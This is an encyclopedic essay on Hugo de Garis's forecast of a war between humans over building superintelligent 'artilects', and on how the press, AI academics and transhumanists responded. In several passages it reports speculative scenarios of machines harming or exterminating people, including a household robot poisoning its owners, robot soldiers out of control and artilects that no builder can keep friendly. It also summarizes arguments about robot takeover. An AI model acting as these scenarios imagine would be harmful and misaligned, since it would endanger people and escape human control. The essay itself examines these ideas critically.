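# How Hugo de Garis's warnings of an artilect war were received

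## What de Garis predicted and how the argument runs

The artilect war is a conflict that Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, predicted for the late twenty-first century. He expected humanity to split over whether to build "artilects" (short for "artificial intellects"), machines vastly more intelligent than any person, and the two sides to fight a war that would kill billions. Machines that turn on their makers feature in his prediction mainly as something one side fears.

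De Garis (born 1947) started out in mathematics and physics, took a doctorate in Brussels in 1992, and spent most of the 1990s at a laboratory in Japan. There he tried to build an artificial brain out of small neural networks, which a special-purpose computer called the CAM-Brain Machine was meant to evolve. He later worked in Brussels, Utah and China, and retired in 2010. He often acknowledged that he was trying to build early versions of the machines he warned about.

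### From the 1989 essay to the 2008 paper

De Garis had outlined his argument by May 1989, when he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay that a philosophy journal published the next year (de Garis, 1990). In it, he compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He foresaw a bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale" between "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras", who would want humans to stay dominant on Earth. He did not estimate how many people would die. As a possible way to avoid the conflict, he suggested that spacecraft could carry the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines there, though he worried that the artilects might come back.

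*The Artilect War* (2001), a book-length draft by de Garis, added the hardware arithmetic, a scenario for how the war would break out, and a word for its death toll, "gigadeath". A short version, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, appeared in February 2001 on the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The book was published in 2005. In 2008, de Garis summarized the case under numbered headings in a conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*.

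Between 1989 and 2001, de Garis changed the space colony's role in his prediction from an escape to the place where the war starts.

### Machines far beyond the brain

The argument begins with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. De Garis ran the trend forward to about 2020 and concluded that a memory would by then store one bit, a single 0 or 1, on each atom. An object the size of an apple has about 10^24 atoms, so it would hold about 10^24 bits. (The year 2020 passed with commercial memory nowhere near that density. This upsets his timetable more than his point about what matter could hold.)

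Heat limits how big a computer can be. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and destroying information in this way releases heat. De Garis said that circuits packed at atomic density would explode. A "reversible" gate has as many outputs as inputs, so the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. It destroys no information and so, in principle, releases no heat. De Garis ranked reversible computing among the great scientific discoveries of the twentieth century because he thought it removed any limit on size. A computer could then fill a room, a city or an asteroid, which he estimated has about 10^40 atoms.

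In 1997 he compared those 10^40 bits with the human brain's roughly 10^10 neurons. The comparison means little, because a bit is a unit of information and a neuron is a cell with thousands of connections. The 2001 draft fixes this by allowing a trillion bits to simulate each neuron, which de Garis thought might be more than necessary. A whole brain then takes 10^10 × 10^12 = 10^22 bits, so the asteroid could hold 10^18 brains. Even if each neuron needed a thousand times more bits, the asteroid could hold 10^15.

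He also compared speeds. If the brain has 10^15 connections, each signalling at about ten bits a second, it processes 10^16 bits a second. If each of the asteroid's 10^40 atoms can flip in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the asteroid processes 10^55. The figure in the 2008 paper is 10^52, a thousand times lower, with no explanation for the difference. The discrepancy hardly matters, since the asteroid would still be 10^36 times faster than the brain, rather than 10^39.

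De Garis conceded in 2001 that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and called them prerequisites. In his 2008 paper, he judged the best supercomputers far from intelligent by human standards, though they were already close to his figure for the brain's computing capacity. He expected neuroscientists to use molecule-sized instruments to learn how brains work, leading to a general "intelligence theory" that engineers could apply. If that failed, engineers could copy nature's way of building a brain. His arithmetic therefore shows, at most, that matter could support far more computation than a human brain performs. His prediction of a godlike mind also depends on a forecast about a science that did not yet exist.

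### Why people would build them

De Garis thought artilects could be built without anyone deciding to build one. People would buy talking companions, household robots and teaching machines, then replace them every few years with smarter ones, and whole economies would come to depend on the trade. Every institution would want slightly smarter computers to solve one problem or another, and nobody would find a natural place to stop. He called this process "creeping Cosmism".

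He thought the military pressure was stronger. In the 1989 essay, armed forces keep funding the research because they fear the other side will build smarter robot soldiers. Later versions name the two sides as the United States and China. He argued that without a world government to enforce a limit, neither defence ministry could risk stopping first, and public opposition would only drive the work into secret laboratories. This is an ordinary arms-race argument that doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers, so it would apply just as well to machines only slightly better than people.

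### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

De Garis expected the public to take sides as the gap between robots and people narrowed. One side, the Cosmists, wants artilects built even at the risk of human extinction. Some of their reasons are close to religious. They see human life as short and trivial beside a universe billions of years old, and think that building a higher form of being would give scientists a god they could believe in. Other reasons concern human nature, since de Garis thought people were too curious to leave artilects unbuilt.

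De Garis came to call the other side Terrans. They oppose building artilects because the artilects might destroy humanity, either out of hostility or with the indifference of people swatting mosquitoes. Their best argument comes from de Garis's own research. He built circuits by "evolutionary engineering", which meant generating many at random, testing them, keeping the best, mutating those and repeating the process. This can produce circuits too complex for any human to design, but their complexity also prevents anyone from understanding how they work or predicting what they will do. If artilects have to be made this way, and keep altering themselves afterwards, no builder can promise that they will stay friendly. For this reason, de Garis dismissed the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", which forbid robots to harm people, as naive.

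The Cyborgists stand between the Cosmists and the Terrans, and want to become artilects by adding machine parts to themselves. In 2001 de Garis mostly counted them as Cosmists, partly to keep the story simple, but by 2008 he treated them as a separate camp. Several of his correspondents thought they offered a way to avoid war, since if everyone became an artilect there would be nobody left to fight. He replied that this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He also said that a cubic millimetre of atomic-scale circuitry would outcompute the brain around it by a factor of billions of trillions. To a Terran, a person with such an implant would be an "artilect in human disguise", and harder to spot than a robot.

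De Garis used to ask his audiences to vote Cosmist or Terran at the end of his talks. He had expected about one Cosmist to nine Terrans, but got something between 40/60 and 60/40. He took the even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. However, people who attend a lecture on artificial brains are a poor sample of humanity, and he himself wondered at first whether they were voting more or less at random. He also believed that most people would turn Terran once they were really frightened. That is hard to reconcile with his use of the votes, because a lopsided split suggests a quick suppression of the Cosmists rather than a world war. He answered that the Cosmists, who understood the technology, would see the danger early and prepare.

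### The first strike

The 2001 scenario starts with accidents. Perhaps a household robot poisons its owners, or robot soldiers run out of control. The public demands a ban, and most countries eventually adopt one. The Cosmists go underground, and a few hundred of them set up a colony in the asteroid belt under cover of a mining company. There they work on artilects and on a weapon to protect themselves. When the Terrans find out, each side can destroy the other. The 2008 version stays on Earth. It begins with assassinations and arson, followed by a Terran coup against a world government and a purge of millions. The Cosmists have anticipated this and carry out a purge of their own. De Garis offered the details as a sample of what might happen, but he was surer of the ending.

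Both versions assume that Terrans would have no chance in a war against finished artilects but a roughly even chance against other humans, so they must attack the builders while the builders are still only human. The conflict would therefore need time to develop. De Garis accepted that if machines went from the first signs of real intelligence to runaway growth in under about five years, there would be no great debate and no artilect war, and the outcome would be up to the machines. He bet on a slower rise because he thought the brain would take decades to decipher.

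In a 1997 interview with *Wired* magazine, de Garis had the Terrans refuse even a 0.00000000001 percent chance of extinction. That is a probability of 10^-13, or about 0.0006 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive (this calculation and those below are not his). In the 2008 paper, the Terrans would rather kill a "few million Cosmists" than accept the risk. Counting only lives, a strike that kills three million people to protect six billion makes sense only if the risk of extinction is above 1 in 2,000 and the strike works perfectly. If the strike instead sets off the war de Garis predicts, and three billion people die, the risk would have to be above one in two.

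So the Terrans must either believe in a far larger risk than the one in his example or count extinction as much worse than the deaths it involves. The second view is respectable, since extinction also rules out all future lives. But at a risk of 10^-13, the end of humanity would have to be as bad as 3 × 10^19 deaths, or five billion times the population of the time, to balance three million killings.

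Assuming a larger risk is the easier way to repair the argument, and de Garis offers some support for doing so. His Terrans say that nobody can calculate the danger from machines nobody understands, so nobody can show that it is small. After a few lethal accidents, a frightened public might well put the risk above 1 in 2,000. But de Garis relies instead on the Terrans' demand for zero risk. In 2001 he conceded that the chance of extermination "may be remote" but said that Terrans would accept no chance at all. He used the same premise to dismiss peaceful outcomes. He wrote that it was "definitely a plausible scenario" that artilects would outgrow humanity and leave the planet, but that no responsible Terran leader would take the chance. Governments that have lived with nuclear arsenals for decades do not seem to demand zero risk.

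### Gigadeath

De Garis bases his predicted death toll on a graph in the 2008 paper, which plots the number of people killed in major wars: one million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extends the curve to the late twenty-first century, where it reaches billions. He also cites a total for all political killing in the twentieth century, including purges and genocides. In 2001 he put that total at 200 million, and in 2008 at 300 million.

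The paper gives no equation for the curve, and the result depends heavily on its shape. If deaths multiply at a steady rate, fitted to the Napoleonic figure in 1815 and the Second World War figure in 1945, a major war in 2090 would kill between about 4 and 17 billion people, which is consistent with his "billions". A straight line through the same two points gives 100 to 210 million. Three wars are too few to show which shape is right, especially when they were picked for being the largest of their time. In the six decades between 1945 and his paper, no war's death toll came close to either projection.

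The figure also has little to do with artilects. De Garis called it the characteristic toll of *any* major war fought with late-century weapons. The dispute over artilects is the motive for the war, and a war over a lesser dispute, fought with the same weapons, would presumably be as deadly. He did see the irony that humanity would nearly wipe itself out to avoid the risk of being wiped out by machines.

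### Which side he was on

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases and declined to choose between them. After friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose, he declared himself a Cosmist. In 2001 he wrote that losing the human species would be a lesser tragedy than failing to create artilects, and that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, though he admitted that this sounded monstrous.

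To explain the feeling, he told a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which means that plants, animals and Beethoven never exist. If that is a tragedy, he argued, then so is stopping at humans, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria". The story makes a human-centred view look parochial, but it is less effective at showing that people should accept the bacteria's role, since bacteria had no plans or children to fear for.

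De Garis raised the alarm because he was not wholly a Cosmist. If he were, he said, he would keep quiet and get on with building brains. He thought humanity should have the chance to stop people like him before they got too far, if most people wanted to. He wrote, "Publicly I'm Terran", but said that privately he was a Cosmist. He would have been proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but was horrified that he might be remembered as the father of gigadeath.

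He did not think this obliged him to stop work. He thought human-level machines were decades away, and that less capable ones would take over much dull and dangerous labour in the meantime. In the draft he also asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that billions of people would die as a result. As a Cosmist he would, but he also found the idea repulsive. He concluded that he would have to learn to live with the dilemma.

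## How journalists and AI academics responded, 1997 to 2001

Between 1997 and 2001, newspapers, magazines and television covered de Garis's warning. Journalists could introduce him as a scientist with a laboratory and an extraordinary machine, and several treated the machine as evidence for his warning. The AI academics who replied usually discussed him only in passing, while arguing with better-known colleagues who made similar claims.

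### How the CAM-Brain Machine worked

Genobyte, a small company in Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine to de Garis's ideas. "CAM" stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each tick of a clock, following fixed rules about their neighbours. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, explained how the machine grew neural networks inside such a grid. (Michael Korkin of Genobyte designed the hardware.)

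Each network grew in a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or about 14,000. A string of roughly 100,000 bits controlled the growth. Some bits set which cells would be neurons, and others set whether each neuron would sprout an axon (an outgoing wire) or a dendrite (an incoming one) from each of its six faces. At every later tick, the wires spread into neighbouring blank cells wherever the bits allowed, and they filled the cube after several hundred ticks.

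The network then carried one-bit signals. Each signal ran along an axon to a dendrite, then along the dendrite to its neuron, where it raised or lowered a small counter by one. If the counter passed a threshold, usually two, the neuron fired and the counter reset to zero.

The machine scored each network by comparing its output with a target an engineer had specified. Using these scores, it put a population of about 100 bit strings through several hundred generations of selection and mutation in about a second. The winning network, a "module" of just over 1,000 neurons, went into ordinary computer memory. With 64,000 modules, the memory would hold about 75 million neurons, and the machine could update every cell about 150 times a second, fast enough to control a robot.

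The machine sped up evolving the modules, which was already the easiest part of the job to automate. At one a second, 64,000 modules take less than 18 hours. But a person first had to decide what each module should do and how to score it. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour per module for this, which comes to 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. That doesn't include working out how to connect the modules into a brain.

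The modules were also limited. In one of de Garis and Korkin's examples, the evolved output followed its target curve fairly well, but only for a short time, so longer movements would need several modules taking turns. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel added in his profile, *Hugo de Garis*, that engineers had to specify the exact output they wanted for each input, which is hard for something like getting along with other minds.

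### Demise and kittens, 1997 to 1999

*Wired News* published an interview with de Garis on 28 August 1997 under the headline "The Architect of Man's Demise". The programmer Hal Finney summarized it for an online mailing list the same day. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney 1997) describes the race to build artilects as one of the main forms of competition in the coming century, along with a race in nanotechnology. In this version of the forecast, the Cosmists can still escape to a space colony from an Earth that the Terrans dominate. Finney compared the forecast with that of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who also expected intelligent machines to leave for space.

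*Wired* followed in December with an interview by Roderick Simpson. Its headline, "The Brain Builder", presented de Garis as an engineer, but in the interview he also described his Terrans as unwilling to accept even a minuscule risk of extinction.

In January 1999, with the machine nearly finished, coverage focused on the engineering. BBC News headlined its report "Best brain boosts artificial life". A week later, Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, described a visit by de Garis to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The planned brain would control a robot kitten by radio, and de Garis said he would have succeeded if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour. He admitted that his laboratory in Japan was "a bit fringey" and hoped a working machine would make people take the field seriously. Bashor's article does not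 mention artilects or a war, so it portrays de Garis very differently from *Wired News*.

The *New York Times Magazine* quoted de Garis that August. According to a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article *Hugo de Garis*, he said of artilects, "These machines are godlike. It is human destiny to create them." On its own, the quotation gives only the Cosmist half of his view and does not show that he was also trying to raise an alarm.

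### The coverage of 2000

In January 2000, the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* ran an article about de Garis, which Colvin later reposted to a mailing list (*AI*, 2000). It opened with his fear that his experiments might lead to the extermination of the human race, and asked readers what they thought. It gave much less attention to the machine. It said that the 75 million silicon neurons would be "similar in capability to those in a human brain", but each was only a counter that fired at a count of about two. It also called the robot kitten's brain an "artilect", although it did not meet de Garis's own definition of the term.

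*The Age* then reported de Garis's plans for two successors. One, due about 2007, would have more than 10 billion neurons and be roughly as clever as a "village idiot". The other, due about 2011, would have 1,000 billion, and de Garis expected a public debate by then about whether to go any further. The article also mentioned a future brain "40 times smarter" than the average man. That figure looks like the 2011 machine's 1,000 billion neurons divided by the 23 billion that the newspaper gave for a man's cortex, which would make it a ratio of neuron counts, not of intelligence. *The Age* quoted no critic, and the only other expert it named was Ray Kurzweil, who it said agreed with de Garis.

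Schofield (2000) was more sceptical in *From Tamagatchis to Terminator*, an article in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*. After quoting de Garis on the "Terminator" scenario, Schofield asked why AI should suddenly succeed after decades of having little effect outside a few specialized areas. Moravec answered that earlier researchers had lacked computer power and had been trying to fly a 747 with a rubber-band engine. Schofield also pointed out that the goal of a billion neurons by 2001 had shrunk to a likely maximum of 75 million.

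Schofield turned to Steve Grand, the British designer of the artificial-life game *Creatures*, for a more hopeful view. Grand thought intelligent machines would be just another life form, and said that millions of other species hadn't taken over the world. This is a weak reply to de Garis, because humans more or less have taken over the world, and their intelligence had a lot to do with it.

De Garis made his own case in an article for Times Higher Education, written shortly before he left Japan in February 2000. Almost all of it clearly explains evolvable hardware and the robot kitten. He turns to artilects and the political conflict over building them only in the last paragraph. He gives no steps leading from the kitten to the artilect, though a reader who had just followed his careful account of a real machine might easily have trusted the forecast as much.

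The Discovery Channel broadcast the most dramatic version of de Garis's warnings in June 2000. He wrote on his website that he had spent three weeks filming for about ten minutes of screen time. The locations included a First World War cemetery at Ypres, the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and an "utterly bleak" landscape in Spain. He expected several hundred million people to see it, and could not guess whether they would find the message too fantastical.

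Bryan Moss came across a film featuring de Garis at two in the morning and described it in *Hugo de Garis* (2000). In the film, de Garis said that people often asked whether he was some sort of Frankenstein, and answered, "Yes, I think I am." The film then showed a nuclear bomb, human skulls, a ruined world, and de Garis looking serious beside his machine as he explained that AI could be more destructive than nuclear weapons. Moss called it sensationalism, but de Garis had cooperated with the film and had advertised it beforehand as being about the likelihood of a major war.

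Viewers on the mailing list disagreed about whether this did any good. Moss quoted the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who thought de Garis deserved some credit for thinking ahead but might worsen the conflict by setting it up in such a "cartoonish manner". Moss thought Sandberg was too generous. Yudkowsky (2000), an early writer on AI risk, suspected that de Garis simply enjoyed being on camera.

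### What became of the machine

De Garis had set the original target himself. His 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, said that his group at ATR, the Japanese laboratory, expected to reach a billion neurons on time. It also proposed a national project for Japan with 2,000 "evolutionary engineers". These promises later changed.

| Source | Size of the brain | When the kitten would be ready |
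|---|---|---|
| De Garis, 1997 | 1 billion neurons by 2001 | Robot by the end of 1997, evolved modules in 1998 |
| Bashor, January 1999 | 40 million neurons | Within a couple of years |
| Colvin's copy of *The Age*, January 2000 | 75 million neurons | Some time in 2001 |
| De Garis and Korkin, 2001 | 75 million neurons | In about two years |

Even the smaller totals were what the memory could hold once people had designed, evolved and connected tens of thousands of modules, which they never did. In 2002, de Garis explained why in an account that the writer Damien Broderick posted online, *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002).

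Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, had hired de Garis in February 2000 and bought a CAM-Brain Machine for half a million dollars. It arrived that summer. According to de Garis, the building's air conditioning was inadequate, and switching on the machine often cut off the power. He says that it worked well once Starlab moved to a larger building. (He dates the move to November 2001, presumably meaning 2000, since Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001.)

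By then, he says, the chief executive seemed to think the machine was a dud and had not paid its designer in full. The designer, who had internet access to it, switched it off. De Garis blamed both men, but this is only his side of the dispute. He says he didn't press the chief executive harder partly because he had $100,000 of his own money invested in Starlab. He left for his summer conferences hoping that a loan would settle the debt, but the laboratory went bankrupt before he got back.

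He had seen the machine run for about a month. He insisted that it evolved modules in a few seconds and was breathtaking to watch. There were three other machines, one each in Japan, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States, but he knew of no progress on them either.

According to the 2006 Wikipedia article, de Garis's method produced simple functions such as XOR, which gives a 1 when its two inputs differ, but nothing that anyone could consider a brain. The article also reports the criticism that he treated the complexity of his circuits alone as a breakthrough, when the harder problem was getting complex circuits to do something useful. The same criticism applies to most of the press coverage.

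By 2002 de Garis's group was working on quantum algorithms, which he expected to make evolutionary methods largely redundant. He still maintained that the basic idea of building brains with evolvable hardware was sound, and that the project had only been delayed.

### The academic replies

Robotics researcher Chris Malcolm gave the bluntest reply in an undated web page, *Why robots won't rule the world*, which collected arguments against the idea that superintelligent machines would supersede humanity. He was surprised that so many well-educated people took the idea seriously after newspapers, broadcasts and popular science magazines publicized it, and he offered to explain why it was "silly". That word is a better description of the prediction that robots will inevitably rule than of de Garis's prediction that people will start killing each other before any artilect exists.

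Whitby and Oliver (2000) gave a more careful answer in *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover*, a paper on de Garis, Moravec and Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor at the University of Reading. They accepted that machines might one day dominate humanity, but thought this was neither inevitable nor likely. Another critic, Perri 6, had argued that robots could not act together or exercise judgement without becoming full participants in human society, but Whitby and Oliver did not think this ruled out a takeover.

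Whitby and Oliver had two main reasons for doubting a takeover. First, they argued that intelligence does not automatically bring power, since the cleverest people have never ruled human societies. Second, writers who predicted a takeover assumed that machines able to dominate people would want to, and Whitby and Oliver suspected them of projecting human ambitions onto robots. They added in their notes that existing AI was far from what the three men envisaged, and that the field had a history of impressive techniques that failed to generalize.

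These are good objections to Warwick, who relied heavily on the idea that intelligence leads to power, but they are weaker against de Garis. Whitby and Oliver noticed that de Garis relied on the motives of "pro-robot humans", but they did not follow this up. The war he predicted requires only human motives, because the Terrans' fear could start it even if the machines would never have wanted power.

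The paper's practical advice is more relevant. Whitby and Oliver recommended fail-safe mechanisms, human beings having the final say in decisions, and scrutiny of any government attempt to make people depend on intelligent machines. They believed that societies would make these choices, but de Garis did not, and they did not answer his arms-race argument. They ended by congratulating him, Warwick and Moravec on starting a public debate, and suggested it was time for "a little more reason".

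Other academics argued only against Warwick, though some of their arguments applied equally to de Garis. In a London talk that February, *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* (Humphrys 2000), the computer scientist Mark Humphrys proposed that much of human intelligence lies in culture, which people had two million years to develop without competition from other intelligent life. Machines would have to develop theirs on a planet already full of humans. Humphrys wondered whether anyone would have built even a robotic chimpanzee by 2100. If no one has, de Garis predicted his war at least a century too early.

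In December, the committee of Britain's largest AI society objected to Warwick giving the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures for children. Its statement, Colton (2000), *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, compared people who made such predictions to astrologers and said that most AI researchers did not share their views. The committee regretted having left these views largely unchallenged, but said that its own members avoided predictions about the long-term future of AI.

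### The Zurich debate

De Garis and Warwick debated each other in Zurich on 22 March 2000. De Garis recalled asking Warwick whether he was a Terran or a Cosmist. Warwick said he was against building artilects, and de Garis felt a shiver go up his spine. The exchange reminded him of the early arguments between Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, which he saw as the beginning of the Russian civil war. The comparison is loose, since the White armies in that war were not the Mensheviks. On his website, de Garis announced that he, a Cosmist, had fired the "first shot" in the artilect war.

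This is de Garis's version of the exchange, as Wikipedia relayed it. Warwick's earlier writing makes the answer plausible. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) warned that humanity's reign would soon end and that people were hastening its end. But Warwick had also had a microchip implanted under his skin and called himself a cyborg, and the Wikipedia article argues that he belonged with the Cyborgists. If so, the first person de Garis publicly named as an enemy did not fit the two-sided conflict he was announcing. A disagreement between two professors at a public debate is also very weak evidence that billions of people will fight over the same question.

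### Whether the failure counts against the prediction

De Garis's argument for an artilect war never depended on the robot kitten, and he told Goertzel that "real AI" was still many decades away. The laboratory's bankruptcy in 2001 therefore does not refute it. A successful kitten would not have confirmed it either, because a robot's ability to amuse people for half an hour is almost no evidence of whether they would go to war over its successors.

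The failure counts against de Garis as a forecaster. He knew more about this project than about anything else he forecast, yet his predictions for it were badly wrong even one to four years ahead. Bad luck explains some of this, but the target had already fallen from a billion neurons to 40 million before he joined Starlab. There is little reason to trust his dates for events many decades away.

The CAM-Brain Machine slightly weakens one part of the argument. It was de Garis's first attempt at his fallback route, evolving a brain without a theory of intelligence. It ran for a month, which was too short to test the method fairly. Still, the plan showed that even very fast evolution left people with years of work deciding what to evolve and how to fit it together, and faster chips alone would not have removed that work.

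## Transhumanist replies and the film "Singularity or Bust"

Transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits, and many already expected machines like the ones de Garis described. Most of those who replied to him doubted that the war would happen. Ben Goertzel thought world wars start over older and more ordinary quarrels. Others relied on Ray Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with the machines, which would leave no separate camps to fight.

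### Finney's message and Goertzel's profile

Hal Finney sent his message of August 1997 to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. He contrasted what de Garis and Hans Moravec expected to happen after the machines left for space. Moravec expected a period of stability in which the machines would leave the Earth alone while their skills matured. De Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them, so the Cosmists would have to arm themselves as fast as they could. The disagreement is mainly about how people would react, since distance might keep the machines out of humanity's way for a while but would not reassure anyone who feared what the machines were becoming.

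Finney did not dispute the forecast, but he noted that de Garis was then working on a "milli-brain" of a million neurons and concluded, "Sounds like he's got a ways to go before his machines take over." In 2008 de Garis put the human brain at about 100 billion neurons, which would make the milli-brain one hundred-thousandth of a brain rather than the thousandth its name implies.

Goertzel wrote his profile around 2001, while de Garis was at Starlab. A colleague had asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not", and Goertzel answered that he certainly was not. Much of the profile is admiring. Goertzel wrote that the CAM-Brain Machine could evolve neural networks, its only job, as fast as 10,000 Pentium III computers, the ordinary PCs of the time. It cost $400,000, or $40 per equivalent PC. The machine reminded him how little imagination mainstream AI researchers had. If one maverick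 could get it built, he thought, governments and companies could do far more with a concerted effort.

Goertzel also saw that the manufacturer had stopped making one of the machine's main chips, and that Starlab was paying de Garis's salary without properly funding the brain. He thought the work had taught people something about brain building even if the robot kitten never appeared.

De Garis's position puzzled Goertzel. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had also recently warned the public about new technology while continuing to work in the industry. But Joy worked on internet computing and Lanier on computer vision, which were only indirectly related to the dangers they described. De Garis was building brains while warning that doing so might destroy the world, and Goertzel called him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions".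 De Garis answered that he felt "part of the problem" and therefore had a strong moral obligation to start a debate, which explains his many interviews better than his decision to keep building brains.

Goertzel found de Garis's political predictions much less convincing than his science. He doubted that there would be another world war, and suspected that any such war would be about religion, money and national pride. He still called the dilemma "real and inescapable", and expected the conflict between AI's supporters and opponents to be a huge part of the century's debates, though mixed up with more familiar ones.

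In his 2008 paper, de Garis compared the artilect question with "Who should own capital?", which he said had dominated politics for the previous two centuries and led to the Cold War. The comparison supports Goertzel at least as much as de Garis. Capitalism and communism did divide the world, and millions died in the wars and purges that followed, but national interests were involved throughout, and the two superpowers never fought each other directly.

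De Garis's arms-race argument raises a similar difficulty. If the United States and China went to war, they would fight over power and pride, as Goertzel expected, and both governments would favor building smarter machines. Such a war might kill billions, but it would not be between Cosmists and Terrans.

### Colleagues in Xiamen

Despite his doubts, Goertzel worked with de Garis. By 2008 de Garis was at Xiamen University in southern China, directing the China-Brain Project, which had a budget of three million yuan over four years. The goal was to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural networks. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi, 2010) describes how a desktop supercomputer would evolve each network in seconds and human "brain architects" would decide how to connect them.

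This was a smaller version of the plan from Japan, without the custom-built computer, and it still depended on people to specify every module. De Garis had estimated half an hour per module for the earlier machine. At that rate, 15,000 modules would take one person 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work. A small team could manage that, but someone would still have to work out how to connect the modules into a working brain.

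The two men also edited what the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called the first special issue of an academic journal on artificial brains. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) describes Goertzel as chair of Humanity+, an international transhumanist organization. He also led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or software with the same broad thinking ability as a person.

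Late in 2010 Goertzel began interviewing researchers by email for *H+ Magazine*, replying to their answers and editing the exchanges into dialogues. Goertzel (2013) collected them in *Between Ape and Artilect*, whose title borrows de Garis's word "artilect". Three are with de Garis. One is about whether there will be cyborgs, another is about whether God is an alien mathematician, and in the third de Garis questions Goertzel about the prospects for AGI.

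De Garis and Goertzel were still debating in 2026, at an online event about whether an artilect war was inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. The timed outline in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* shows de Garis opening for about 21 minutes and Goertzel replying for 14. After they had talked together for some ten minutes, the moderator, Adam Ford, brought up the moral motivation of AI. Goertzel later spent almost as long on whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate. So although the debate was billed as being about the war, they spent a good part of it on the character of the machines.

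### "Singularity or Bust"

The filmmaker Raj Dye, a former AI programmer, spent the summer of 2009 following Goertzel and de Garis around Hong Kong and Xiamen. His documentary, "Singularity or Bust", came out in 2012 and went online free in 2013. The title refers to a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans make further change too fast or strange to foresee. Goertzel says the film runs 48 minutes and is mainly about his own thinking and his robotics work with de Garis.

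According to 33rd Square's *Singularity or Bust* (2013), the two men were trying to make a Nao, a small commercial humanoid robot, converse like a human. A viewer posted a running summary of the film, *"Singularity or Bust" full documentary*, on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. According to the summary, the robot first appears about 20 minutes in, when it falls over after being told to go right, and later walks unsteadily, exchanges a few words with the researchers, dances a little and kicks a ball.

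Most of the film is talk. Near the start, viewers hear that a good singularity is possible in about ten years, through AI, nanotechnology or brain-computer links. The film was shot in 2009, and no singularity had happened by the end of 2019. Goertzel thinks that artificial scientists would be the big step, and that building a thinking machine shouldn't be harder than building Google's search engine. He wants to reduce suffering and to free people from death and the limits of the body. Viewers also hear that a superhuman mind would speed up technology so much that humans would no longer be in control.

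De Garis, the pessimist, is in China partly because he hopes to tap generous local funding for computer science. He also regards China as the next great culture and America as stagnant and "fat". He expects a debate as machines catch up with people, and then a violent conflict between Cosmists and Terrans. He considers the worst outcome the most probable and says he is glad he will be dead before it happens. He had said much the same on the Discovery Channel in 2000, adding that he feared for his grandchildren.

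The war is a small part of the film, taking up two of the roughly 25 points in the viewer's summary. Goertzel and de Garis do not seem to argue about it, although their views conflict. Goertzel believes that people can predict the events leading up to a singularity but nothing beyond it. De Garis's war comes before the singularity, so by Goertzel's rule people could forecast it. The same rule makes Goertzel's hopes for life after the singularity harder to support. But if the optimistic timetable of a singularity within ten years had been right, the war would probably not have happened, because it requires decades of household robots and growing public alarm.

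According to the film's closing titles, de Garis's laboratory has been dismantled and the Chinese government is reconsidering whether home robots can make money. Goertzel continues to work with robots.

The LessWrong viewer could not tell whom the film was for. The viewer thought that there were better introductions for newcomers to the singularity, that people who knew the subject would learn little, and that the human story wasn't strong enough to make up for this. The robot looked to the viewer like "a cleverbot with legs" (Cleverbot is a chatbot). The other commenters ignored the artilect war and argued about Goertzel's belief that even a coin has a trace of consciousness. One called the belief silly, and another defended it at length.

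The film did better elsewhere. Danaylov (2013), in *Singularity or Bust*, reported that it had played in cinemas around the world and won best documentary at a Hollywood festival. Goertzel (2016), in *The film "Machine of Human Dreams"*, found the style of Dye's film "a bit home-movie-ish at times" but thought it captured a slice of his life accurately. He was its main subject, so his opinion is more useful as evidence that the film represents him fairly than as a review.

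### "Transcendent Man"

De Garis plays a different role in "Transcendent Man" (2009), Barry Ptolemy's documentary about Ray Kurzweil, where he appears as one of the critics. He and Kurzweil largely agreed about how powerful machines would become, but differed over what that would mean for humanity. In a 2008 paper, de Garis recommends a BBC programme, "Human V2.0", in which the two discuss whether artilects will be good for people. Kurzweil is optimistic and de Garis pessimistic.

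David Cowan, a venture capitalist who reviewed "Transcendent Man" for MIT Technology Review, was won over by Kurzweil. He wrote that de Garis and another critic, a Stanford professor named Hurlbut, at first seemed "so much more grounded than Kurzweil", but that as the film went on, the audience began to wonder who the madman was. By the end, Cowan wrote, de Garis was "rambling on" about a world war over "robotic rights".

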